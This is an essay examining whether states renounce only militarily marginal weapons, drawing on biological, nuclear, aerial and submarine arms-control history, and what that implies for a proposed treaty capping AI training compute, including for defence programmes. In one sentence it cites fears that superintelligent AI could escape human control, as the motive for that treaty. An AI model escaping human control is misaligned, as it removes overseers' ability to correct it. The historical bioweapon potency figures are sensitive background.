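# Why states keep weapons they judge decisive, and what this means for limits on military AI training

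## The argument in premises, and the terms it uses

Arms control refers to agreements by which states limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. Its record is uneven. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most states have since joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which they promise never to develop, produce or stockpile them. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France still hold nuclear weapons, and none of the five has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. A common explanation is that governments saw little military use for biological weapons but considered nuclear weapons very useful.

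That explanation now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that would put a ceiling on the training of AI systems, because they fear that machines much more capable than people could escape human control. A ceiling of this kind would achieve little if armed forces and intelligence services could ignore it. It would have to cover defence programmes, meaning AI development run by or for those services. Many analysts infer from the history of weapons that the major powers will refuse. Their reasoning has four steps:

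1. States renounce only those weapons that they judge marginal or redundant.
2. The major powers believe that advanced AI may be decisive.
3. A training limit that binds defence programmes would mean forgoing that capability.
4. So the major powers will refuse such a limit unless their belief changes.

Premise 1 is a strict version of the utility thesis, the claim that states renounce weapons they judge marginal or redundant and keep those they judge decisive. The word "only" in the premise means that states never renounce a weapon they think might be decisive. If that is true, the refusal in step 4 follows from the other steps. If states merely tend to keep such weapons, step 4 is a forecast, and its reliability depends on how strong the tendency is and how closely AI resembles the weapons for which it has been observed.

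### Where premise 1 comes from

The modern form of the idea is almost a century old. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, studied the records of the 1899 and 1907 Hague peace conferences to find out what such meetings could limit. Conditions in 1899 were about as good as they ever get. The Russian Czar had called the conference to curb armaments, all the great powers attended, and the public expected results. The delegates still did not restrict high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines or torpedoes. They condemned the dropping of projectiles from balloons and the use of expanding bullets. Royse calls these bullets inefficient, though Britain, which made them for its colonial wars, disagreed. He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

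His neatest case is the explosive bullet. Governments banned it in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, before any army had fired it in war. It then proved useful in air combat during the First World War, and the jurists who drafted rules of aerial warfare at The Hague in 1923 included a rule allowing it for that purpose. States never adopted the draft, which weakens the example somewhat.

Royse expected this pattern because, inside a country, the state can hold back one interest for the sake of another, but no authority above sovereign states does the same for them. Each therefore follows its own military interest, apart from some restraint that comes from the culture of the time. In his foreword he goes further and writes that no power in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. His claim doesn't rule out limits that weaken rivals equally, since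 these may disadvantage neither side. In 1856, for instance, the United States refused to give up privateers, the private ships that governments licensed to seize enemy merchant ships, because its own navy was small. But it offered to give them up if the other powers would exempt all private property at sea from capture.

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the American legal scholar Watts (2015) asks which traits of a weapon predict whether states will accept rules on it. He finds six: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how much it upsets the existing order, and its notoriety with the public. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, and he distinguishes two senses of it.

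Access is the ability to reach an enemy that other weapons cannot. Flame weapons can reach into trenches and bunkers, and after long campaigns against them, states have agreed only to limit their use where civilians are concentrated. Aircraft provided another kind of access. In 1899 states accepted a five-year ban on bombing from balloons, but when it came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal.

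The other sense is dominance, the power to win battles or whole wars. Watts's example is the atomic bomb, and he expects states to be just as unwilling to regulate any new weapon of comparable power. He grants that nobody can be sure nuclear weapons would win a war between two nuclear powers. Their owners keep them anyway, either to win wars or as the only effective deterrent to an enemy's nuclear weapons. His claim concerns the law of war, which governs how wars are fought, so it does not cover treaties that limit the size of nuclear arsenals. One of the less important weapon traits he lists favours early action on AI, because states have been somewhat readier to regulate weapons that armies have not yet fielded.

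Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, express the same thought as a balance between a weapon's military value and what they call its horribleness. A weapon has military value if it is effective, gives unique access or brings a decisive advantage on the battlefield. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger that a weapon will destabilise relations between states. Their leading example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are by far the more horrible, yet states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, a difference Lamberth and Scharre attribute to military value.

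On their account, states must both want a limit and be able to agree on a clear line, keep to it and check that others do, which gets harder as more states have to join. This complicates the evidence for premise 1. When states fail to limit a powerful weapon, they may have valued it too much or seen no way to catch a cheat, and the failure alone is consistent with either explanation.

The scholarship behind Premise 1 does not quite support the word "only" in its strict form. Royse qualifies the claim with "more or less", Watts says that states have "rarely" given up a truly effective weapon, and Lamberth and Scharre say that arms control succeeds "most often" where weapons are not especially valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of their study, Scharre and Lamberth also warn against the simple conclusion that states can never ban a weapon with military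 value.

### Marginal, redundant and decisive weapons

A weapon is marginal if it adds little to what a state's forces can achieve. One example is the free balloon of 1899, which drifted with the wind and which Royse judged practically worthless for bombing.

A redundant weapon is effective, and can even be fearsome, but another weapon or an ally already does its job. Poison gas and clouds of germs can penetrate fortifications, for example, but Watts points out that portable flame weapons do this far better, because gas and germs act slowly, linger, cost more and may blow back on the troops who release them. A state loses little by giving up a redundant weapon, but only while the substitute remains. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, similarly observes that states resist bans on a weapon that is their only means to some end.

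Decisive is a much stronger word than useful. A decisive weapon is one thought able to settle a war or a rivalry, so that a state without it would face defeat or submission if a rival had it. The atomic bomb in August 1945 is the standard example. Most weapons fall between decisive and marginal. The utility thesis does not cover them, but Premise 1 implies that states keep all those that are not redundant.

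All three labels refer to judged value, the military worth that decision-makers ascribe to a weapon, which may differ from its real worth. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915 in search of a weapon that would win the war, but gas did not win it. The utility thesis concerns Germany's judgement of gas. Premise 2 likewise concerns governments' judgement of AI, because a mistaken belief would influence a government as much as a correct one.

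A weapon's judged value also depends on who is judging it. In the introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy recounts how the inventor Robert Fulton, under contract to the British government, built a submarine boat and blew up the brig Dorothea in October 1805. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and British support for Fulton soon ended. Earl St Vincent had already called Prime Minister Pitt a fool for encouraging a way of fighting that the masters of the sea did not want. Fulton's demonstration had succeeded, but Britain had more to lose from such weapons than to gain.

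This makes the thesis hard to test, because anyone can claim afterwards that states must have thought little of a weapon they gave up. The thesis has content only if evidence other than the decision itself shows how states judged the weapon, such as staff studies, budgets or cabinet papers from before the decision.

### Four kinds of limit

The word "limit" covers commitments that require a state to give up very different amounts. Renunciation means giving up a whole class of weapon, including the right to build it, as parties to the Biological Weapons Convention do. A cap restricts the number, size or quality of a weapon but lets each side keep some. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, for example, fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. A rule on use, such as the restriction on using flame weapons near civilians, governs how or against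 whom a state may use a weapon but leaves the state free to possess and develop it. A development limit applies earlier, to the research, testing or production that creates a capability. The 1963 treaty that banned its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water is an example.

The utility thesis is about renunciation. A state that would never renounce a weapon may still accept a cap on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. So the argument about AI depends on whether a training limit is more like renouncing a weapon or capping it, and deciding that requires some explanation of what training is.

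### What a training limit would limit

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A computer sets these numbers, rather than an engineer by hand. It gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across enormous collections of text. Developers call this first stage pre-training. In post-training they adjust the model further, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Running the finished model is called inference.

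The usual measure of training is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each word-fragment of training text:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × word-fragments

A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion fragments of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

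That is just over the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and doesn't restrict smaller ones. It sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. The main limit is low by current standards. By their estimates, two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 from China and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI, used four and five times that much compute, respectively.

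Computation appeals to treaty drafters because it needs hardware that inspectors can find. The draft would allow no more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. At the chip's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, sixteen would take two years of non-stop work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would take twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so both times would be longer. Inference needs far less computation than training, and a finished model is a file that people can copy, leak or steal. Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider training the most effective stage to control.

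Limits on training apply before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Most weapons treaties define a weapon by its function. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, forbids lasers designed to blind and leaves armies free to use other kinds. A large AI model has no single function. The same system may write software, summarise intelligence reports and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and Scher and colleagues stress that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A government that accepts a ceiling on training therefore gives up abilities it cannot list, and it cannot write exceptions for the militarily valuable ones. The first article of the draft agreement binds each state's own conduct as well as that of companies on its territory, so a defence ministry would not be exempt.

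This is a good but incomplete case for premise 3. A training limit is a development limit, and its severity depends on where the ceiling is set. Accepting a ceiling below the level at which a government expects AI to become decisive comes close to renunciation, while a higher ceiling works more like a cap. Nobody knows where that level is, and it changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a run nine times as large today, which is why their draft also restricts research on training methods.

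Premise 3 also leaves out the rival's behavior. By the definition above, a weapon is decisive when one side has it and the other doesn't. If both sides kept to a ceiling, neither would be at that disadvantage, so the loss a government fears from signing depends heavily on whether it believes the other side would comply.

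## Weapons given up as marginal or redundant

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for any rival to do the same. A government would be unlikely to do that with a weapon it thought could decide a war, so the case is standard evidence for the utility thesis. It is also one of the few cases that outsiders can check, because the government has declassified many papers showing what officials thought of the weapons in the months before President Richard Nixon made the decision.

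Nixon gave up a working arsenal of biological weapons. *Biological warfare* (Tucker, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, lists what the Army held by the late 1960s: the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents chosen to sicken people rather than kill them, and two toxins (poisons produced by living organisms). The Army had loaded these into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The programme was more than 25 years old and, in Tucker's view, had only just come to fruition.

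### The review of 1969

The Nixon administration began reviewing its chemical and biological weapons because it was worried about publicity. A nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong in 1968 and killed 3,000 sheep, and American forces were drawing loud criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces what followed through declassified papers. On 30 April 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, expected the criticism to grow and asked for a study of the weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one on 28 May.

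*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), by Tucker and Erin Mahan, reconstructs the argument inside the government. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, found biological weapons slow, unreliable and redundant alongside nuclear arms. They were slow because a soldier who breathes in bacteria can keep fighting until the disease develops, which usually takes days. The committee wanted the United States to renounce the weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pressed this advice on Kissinger in October and urged him to publicise the decision widely if the President agreed.

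The Pentagon produced two opposing papers, one from the military staff, who favoured the weapons, and one from Laird's civilian analysts, who saw little use for them. Its contribution to the review came late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline.

The clearest statement of how officials judged the weapons is a top secret summary that the staff of the National Security Council wrote for a meeting on 30 October. The staff accepted that the weapons were potent, writing that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But they thought lethal agents were useful only for killing whole populations, and that nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. A reply in kind would come too late, because the United States would have to detect the attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological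 weapons redundant. Lethal agents therefore had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only sickened people might help, but only if the United States used them first, against a poor and unprepared enemy that couldn't escalate.

The staff's view of the threat is just as important for the utility thesis. They accepted that a secret biological attack could kill a large part of the American population, but thought that the United States probably couldn't identify the attacker and that having its own biological weapons wouldn't help. Public health measures and better warning devices might help a little. By that reasoning the weapons were far from decisive, because the United States would be no worse off without them against a biologically armed enemy.

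The staff considered whether to keep a full arsenal, only the agents that sicken rather than kill, research on both offence and defence, or research for defence alone. Each of the first three options would do serious political damage, and the staff could find little military benefit in them. Only the last would allow the United States to support a British draft treaty banning the weapons. Laird's office recommended it, and the other agencies agreed. Someone added "except JCS" by hand to the sentence recording that agreement, meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Tucker and Mahan recount that the Chiefs dissented but later backed down.

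Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. Neither he nor Kissinger mentions it in his memoirs, which Wampler finds remarkable. The omission is less surprising if both men thought they had given up very little.

### What the Pentagon wanted to keep

Laird also accepted the loss of biological weapons because he wanted to protect chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more, and he feared that the public treated the two as one. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he told his staff in the summer of 1969 to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes. The first instruction in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decision, was to drop the term and refer instead to a chemical warfare programme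 and a biological research programme.

Chemical weapons are a useful test of the idea that states give up weapons because they are redundant. The same October summary includes the argument that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, which would have made chemical weapons redundant too. Laird's office still recommended keeping them, and the United States did not renounce them until two decades later.

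Nerve gas was useful to a commander in a way that germs were not, because it works quickly. An army that expects gas has to fight in masks and heavy suits, and a reply in kind forces the attacker to do the same. Germs were too slow to impose this burden, and nuclear weapons could deter gas but could not impose it either. This argument assumed a war in Europe in which both sides used gas and neither used nuclear weapons. The staff complained that nobody had properly considered how likely such a war was. Whether a weapon was redundant therefore depended partly on which war officials had in mind.

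The November decision did not settle what to do about toxins. They come from living organisms but are not alive and do not reproduce, so officials could class them as either chemical or biological weapons. A December memorandum to Kissinger listed a stock of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes illness, and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the illness-causing toxin deserved further research. Nixon gave up toxins in February 1970. They had little military value, and keeping them would have invited doubts about the larger promise to give up biological weapons, because a plant that grows bacteria for their toxin looks much like one that grows them as a weapon.

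Wampler describes a 1975 Senate investigation that found the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. The CIA had worked with Army scientists since 1952 on poisons for assassinating foreign leaders. Nuclear weapons cannot serve that purpose, so germs and toxins could still be useful to the CIA even if they were redundant for the Air Force.

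### What the field trials had shown

Officials argued against biological weapons largely on the grounds that they were unreliable. But the Army had spent years testing them, and some of the trials had gone very well. In the Shady Grove series, a Skyhawk attack aircraft sprayed infectious bacteria over the Pacific at night, and the wind carried the cloud towards five tugboats spaced up to 100 miles downwind, with caged monkeys on board. Tucker reports that in the largest test a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If the cloud stayed that long, it swept about 1,900 square miles, an area larger than Rhode Island. He concludes that the tests showed it was feasible to attack the population of an entire city.

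Tucker dates the series to 1964, but *Shady Grove* (2001), a fact sheet the Department of Defense issued to help veterans with health claims, gives the dates as 22 January to 9 April 1965. It describes the trials as part of a programme to learn how vulnerable American warships were. It also confirms that the aircraft sprayed the live organisms that cause Q fever and tularemia, as well as a harmless stand-in. The two accounts of the trials' purpose are compatible, since a trial can test a ship's defences and a weapon's reach at the same time.

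Other estimates support Tucker on potency. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, cites a 1970 World Health Organization calculation that 50 kilograms of anthrax could cause 200,000 casualties in a city the size of Boston. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, later put the possible toll from less than 100 kilograms at up to three million, comparable to that of a thermonuclear weapon. Koblentz accepts that there are drawbacks, such as delayed effects, sensitivity to weather and danger to friendly troops, but he thinks an attacker could overcome most of them by choosing the agent, target and timing carefully.

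Nixon had justified his decision by calling the weapons unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and capable of starting global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in many kinds of weather, and none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared poor countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap counter to the US nuclear arsenal, and that Nixon renounced them partly to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having.

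That motive would make sense for a country in America's position. A cheap weapon that can threaten cities adds little to the power of a state that can already destroy them, but a great deal to the power of a state that cannot. The most powerful state is therefore better off if nobody has such a weapon, which is also why Britain had little reason to encourage Fulton's submarine. Tucker also thinks that many more countries would probably have pursued the weapons without the renunciation.

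But the message cannot be the whole explanation. The National Security Council staff gave their low opinion of the weapons in a secret document. They had no reason to mislead Kissinger, and the science advisers had reached a similar view in the summer. So the private papers support the claim that officials saw little military value in the weapons, even if their public reasons were exaggerated.

Officials could know about the Shady Grove trials and still reach that view. A steady breeze over open sea is about the best condition for a spray attack, and a general planning one over Europe could not count on it. More importantly, the trials had demonstrated a way to attack cities, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons for that. The lethal agents, at least, are therefore better described as redundant than as ineffective. General J. H. Rothschild, the retired head of the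 American programme, said in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That would have made the weapon close to decisive, but the government that gave it up did not share his opinion.

Whether states gave up weapons as marginal or as redundant matters for the argument about AI. If states give up only weapons that don't work, past cases give little reason to expect a limit on anything powerful. If they also give up powerful weapons when they can do the same job another way, a limit is more plausible, but only for a government that has the substitute and expects to keep it.

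### The Soviet Union did the opposite

At about the time Nixon was closing the American biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union set up a large new one, even though it also had a vast nuclear arsenal and, by the American reasoning, should have found biological weapons redundant. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government was building on new discoveries in biology, above all genetic engineering, and hoped to create strains of bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than those found in nature.

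This suggests that Soviet officials may have shared some of the American doubts about existing agents. But they expected science to remove the faults, so they were judging weapons they hoped to have, whereas American officials in 1969 were mostly judging existing ones. A government thinking about AI is in the Soviet position, because under a training limit it would mostly give up abilities that nobody has built yet.

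The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, it ran a covert programme in breach of the treaty for more than fifteen years. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) describes a Soviet effort that employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades in all, and probably produced effective munitions. Most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

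Moscow seems to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and Washington was partly responsible. In the late 1960s the US government ran a secret campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Wampler suspects that the later news of the CIA's hidden stock had a similar effect.

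All of this is consistent with premise 1, which does not require states to renounce every weapon they judge redundant. A state that signs a treaty while expanding its programme has not renounced the weapon. But the Soviet case weakens confidence that redundancy is enough to make a state give up a weapon. The Soviet government spent enormous sums on a class of weapon that another government with a similar nuclear arsenal thought superfluous.

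The two may be reconcilable if the weapons did different jobs. Cross and Carus distinguish weapons that are substitutes, with equivalent effects, from weapons that complement each other. They cite Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet programme, who contrasted nuclear weapons, which destroy things as well as people, with biological weapons, which cause only casualties. A planner who wanted both effects would not have considered biological weapons redundant. But there is little evidence that Soviet planners thought this way. Little is known of Soviet doctrine, and Cross and Carus note that the military may never have worked out how to use the weapons on a battlefield. They attribute the few large postwar programmes, including the American one, mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of rivals.

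### How far low utility explains the wider record

Cross and Carus make the broadest case that biological weapons are rare because governments see little use for them. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, with never more than ten at once. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War were the only large-scale use. Programmes often began with an enthusiastic scientist, and in some cases officials looked for a military purpose only afterwards. The United States, Britain and France abandoned their biological weapons and relied on nuclear deterrence instead.

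They think the weapons' low utility explains the record better than a taboo does, though they also give some weight to the weapons' bad reputation. In their view, governments readily outlaw weapons that seem useless, especially if this earns them diplomatic credit, and the norm then develops from the agreement. Their best evidence comes from recent years, when, they argue, the norm against biological weapons has come under increasing challenge but the number of programmes has not risen. If the norm had been holding governments back, some should have started programmes by now.

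The argument is weaker where Cross and Carus infer from the near absence of biological warfare that governments saw no value in the weapons. A weapon can be valuable as a deterrent even if nobody uses it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few people would conclude that governments think nuclear weapons useless. Cross and Carus answer that biological weapons deter badly, because a state has to announce that it has a weapon to deter with it, and almost every state has promised not to have biological weapons. Koblentz also finds that biological weapons lack the deterrent benefits of nuclear ones, and that the secrecy around them undermines deterrence. But the answer partly depends on the ban, so it can't fully separate the weapons' low utility from the norm against them.

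The timing also makes the count of countries harder to interpret, because the number of programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the convention entered into force in 1975. Cross and Carus concede that in most cases nobody knows exactly why a government started a programme. The American papers of 1969 are much better evidence of how valuable a government judged the weapons to be, because they were written before the decision and give reasons.

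### Nuclear programmes that ended

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of redundancy because almost nobody thinks they are marginal in general. If the utility thesis is right, a state gives them up only when something about its position has reduced their value. Sweden, South Africa and Ukraine are the usual examples, but the three cases differ considerably.

#### Sweden

Sweden was neutral in the Cold War, but its military planned mainly for a Soviet attack. Its defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly argued that Sweden should have them. The military wanted relatively small weapons to use against an invasion fleet, the ports it sailed from and the beaches where it landed. This purpose was serious, and Sweden had the uranium, reactors and scientists to pursue it. The governing Social Democrats, who were divided, put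 off a decision in the late 1950s and funded research into protection against nuclear attack, some of which also helped keep the option of a bomb open. In 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

By then the military case had weakened. Swedish planners assumed that a Soviet attack on Sweden would be part of a larger war, in which NATO would tie down most of the Soviet forces. They also had reason to expect Western help. In a secret 1960 policy paper, the United States committed itself to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. This protection was informal, since no treaty obliged anyone to defend Sweden, and the country's neutrality meant that its leaders could hardly admit to relying on outside help.

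Redundancy explains Sweden's decision not to build a bomb reasonably well, although protection from an informal ally, rather than another weapon, made the bomb redundant. But there are other explanations. In *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016), the historian Thomas Jonter shows how closely the weapons plans were tied to Sweden's civilian nuclear programme, which came to depend on American fuel and technology supplied for peaceful use only. A bomb would also have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and many Social Democrats opposed it on principle. Because Swedish leaders could not discuss the ally's protection openly, the written record probably understates its importance, though by how much is unknown.

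Sweden accepted a substitute that was much less certain than a weapon of its own. A state that gives up a weapon as redundant may therefore accept some loss of security if the alternative is good enough and the weapon has other serious drawbacks.

#### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It completed six devices, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the programme until March 1993, in a speech to parliament.

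According to the speech, the government had never planned to use the bombs in battle. It had built them in the 1970s and 1980s, when Cuban troops were in Angola and South Africa was increasingly isolated. If an attack threatened, it would hint at its capability, then tell Washington privately, and finally reveal it or test a bomb, hoping to bring in the Western powers. By the end of 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed on a Cuban withdrawal and on independence for Namibia, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk said the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations.

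This is close to the utility thesis, but it isn't quite redundancy in the sense used here, because the bombs' purpose had largely disappeared rather than been taken over by another weapon or ally. South Africa had judged its bombs useful in 1980 and marginal in 1990, though they had not become any less powerful.

De Klerk's account is also a politician's defense of his own decision after the fact. The threat faded and the leadership changed within about a year of each other, so it is hard to know whether his predecessor, P. W. Botha, would have disarmed in the same circumstances. De Klerk was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), and many observers suspect that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to an ANC-led successor. If they are right, the government considered the bombs not only useless but potentially dangerous once someone else controlled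 them.

#### Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest of the three cases for premise 1. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukraine transferred the last of them to Russia in 1996.

Ukraine could not fire the nuclear weapons on its territory because Moscow controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine claimed ownership of the warheads and could obstruct a launch, but the weapons needed regular maintenance from Russian specialists. Most of the missiles had been built to reach the United States, while Ukraine was worried about neighboring Russia. Weapons it couldn't fire added little to Ukraine's forces, so on a narrow reading it gave up something marginal.

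The narrow reading leaves out what Ukraine might have done with time. It had a large missile industry and experienced nuclear scientists. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn argues that Ukraine could probably have gained control of part of the arsenal, but with serious economic and political consequences. Some people at the time thought the weapons were worth those consequences. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter Russia, and members of the Ukrainian parliament made similar arguments. If they were right, Ukraine gave up the chance to have a weapon that might decide whether it survived.

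In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to hand over the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and promises about its security. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they made no commitment to defend it. Russia broke this promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022.

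None of this had happened when Ukrainian leaders made their choice. Their economy was collapsing, and they badly wanted Western recognition. Ukraine had already declared in 1990, before independence, that it intended to be free of nuclear weapons, in large part because of the Chernobyl disaster. The leaders treated the warheads as an asset whose value came largely from how much other governments wanted them gone.

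The evidence suggests that the warheads had little military value to Ukraine in 1991 because it could not fire them, which supports a defense of premise 1. But when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994, it also permanently gave up the right to build its own deterrent. Some of the people making the decision thought that right might be vital, and they traded it away because the consequences of keeping it would have been too severe. This conflicts with the strict version of the premise. If a state can trade away a weapon that might have become decisive, whether it refuses to do so depends partly on what it is offered and how much it would suffer by holding out. The United States and China are far harder to pressure or compensate than Ukraine was in 1994.

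## Commitments that changed when a weapon's judged value changed

Comparing different weapons gives the utility thesis only limited support. Biological and nuclear weapons differ in judged value, but also in how much the public loathes them and how easily a state can hide them, and either of those differences might explain why governments gave up one and kept the other. Following a single weapon over time removes part of this problem, because most of its other traits stay the same. If the thesis is right, governments should back out of a commitment when they come to value the weapon more, and become more willing to renounce it when they value it less.

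Bombing aircraft, submarines and anti-personnel mines gained value after states had agreed to limits on them. Chemical weapons eventually lost much of their value. The agreements on aircraft and submarines only restricted use, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a state than giving up the weapon. They are still useful evidence, because a government that drops a rule on use once a weapon looks valuable would be very unlikely to have given up the weapon itself.

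### Bombing from the air

The balloons of 1899 were poor bombers, but the delegates at The Hague expected steerable, more accurate ones before long, so they made their ban on bombing from balloons expire after five years. *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also limited the ban to wars between its parties and let it lapse as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

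France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified this cautious promise, but Britain refused. Lord Wolseley, the head of the British Army, wanted his forces to explore bombing from balloons, because better weapons could make up for a lack of men.

The ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired on 4 September 1905. By then the Wright brothers had flown and Count Zeppelin was building airships in Germany. The second Hague conference, in 1907, adopted a new declaration, to last until a third conference met. The legal scholars Schindler and Toman write, in a note reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, that progress in aviation had made the great powers more reserved. Britain and the United States ratified the new declaration on 27 November 1909, according to the Dutch government's list of parties under *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles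 and explosives from balloons*. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia are not on the list. Arthur Kuhn, a lawyer writing in 1910, thought that France, Germany and Italy had objected mainly because of their own advances in aeronautics.

Britain had changed its mind in the opposite direction. It refused the ban when it thought bombing would help a small army, and supported it once aircraft seemed to threaten the navy's command of the sea. As aircraft were judged more valuable, states that expected to gain from them abandoned the limit, while Britain, which expected to lose, came to support it. This is a problem for anyone designing a limit, because the states that abandoned it were the ones best able to build bombers.

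The third conference never met, so the declaration of 1907 is formally still in force, but it has restrained almost nobody. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Italy had not signed the declaration, and the Ottomans had signed but not ratified it. By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

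The 1907 conference also extended an existing rule against attacking undefended towns to cover attacks "by whatever means". Lamberth and Scharre point out that the rule's drafters did not foresee how weak defences against bombers would be. A town with a few guns around it might count as defended even if the guns could not protect it.

The timing of the great powers' change of position fits the utility thesis well, as do the reasons people gave at the time. But the states had promised very little in 1899 and let that promise lapse on the date they had set, so no government broke its word in 1907.

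### Submarines and merchant ships

Submarines were subject to a rule that navies had developed for surface ships. A warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop it, and could sink it only after bringing the people on board to safety. A cruiser could do this easily enough, but few naval officers before 1914 worried about whether a submarine could, because most thought of submarines as weapons against warships. Admiral Lord Fisher of the Royal Navy was an exception, and said shortly before the war that submarines would have to sink merchant ships without warning. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, replied that no civilised power would do such a thing.

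Germany at first tried to follow the rule. Lamberth and Scharre explain that a submarine had to surface and give warning, which left it vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It retreated in stages under American protests, which grew much stronger after a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* that May, killing nearly 1,200 people.

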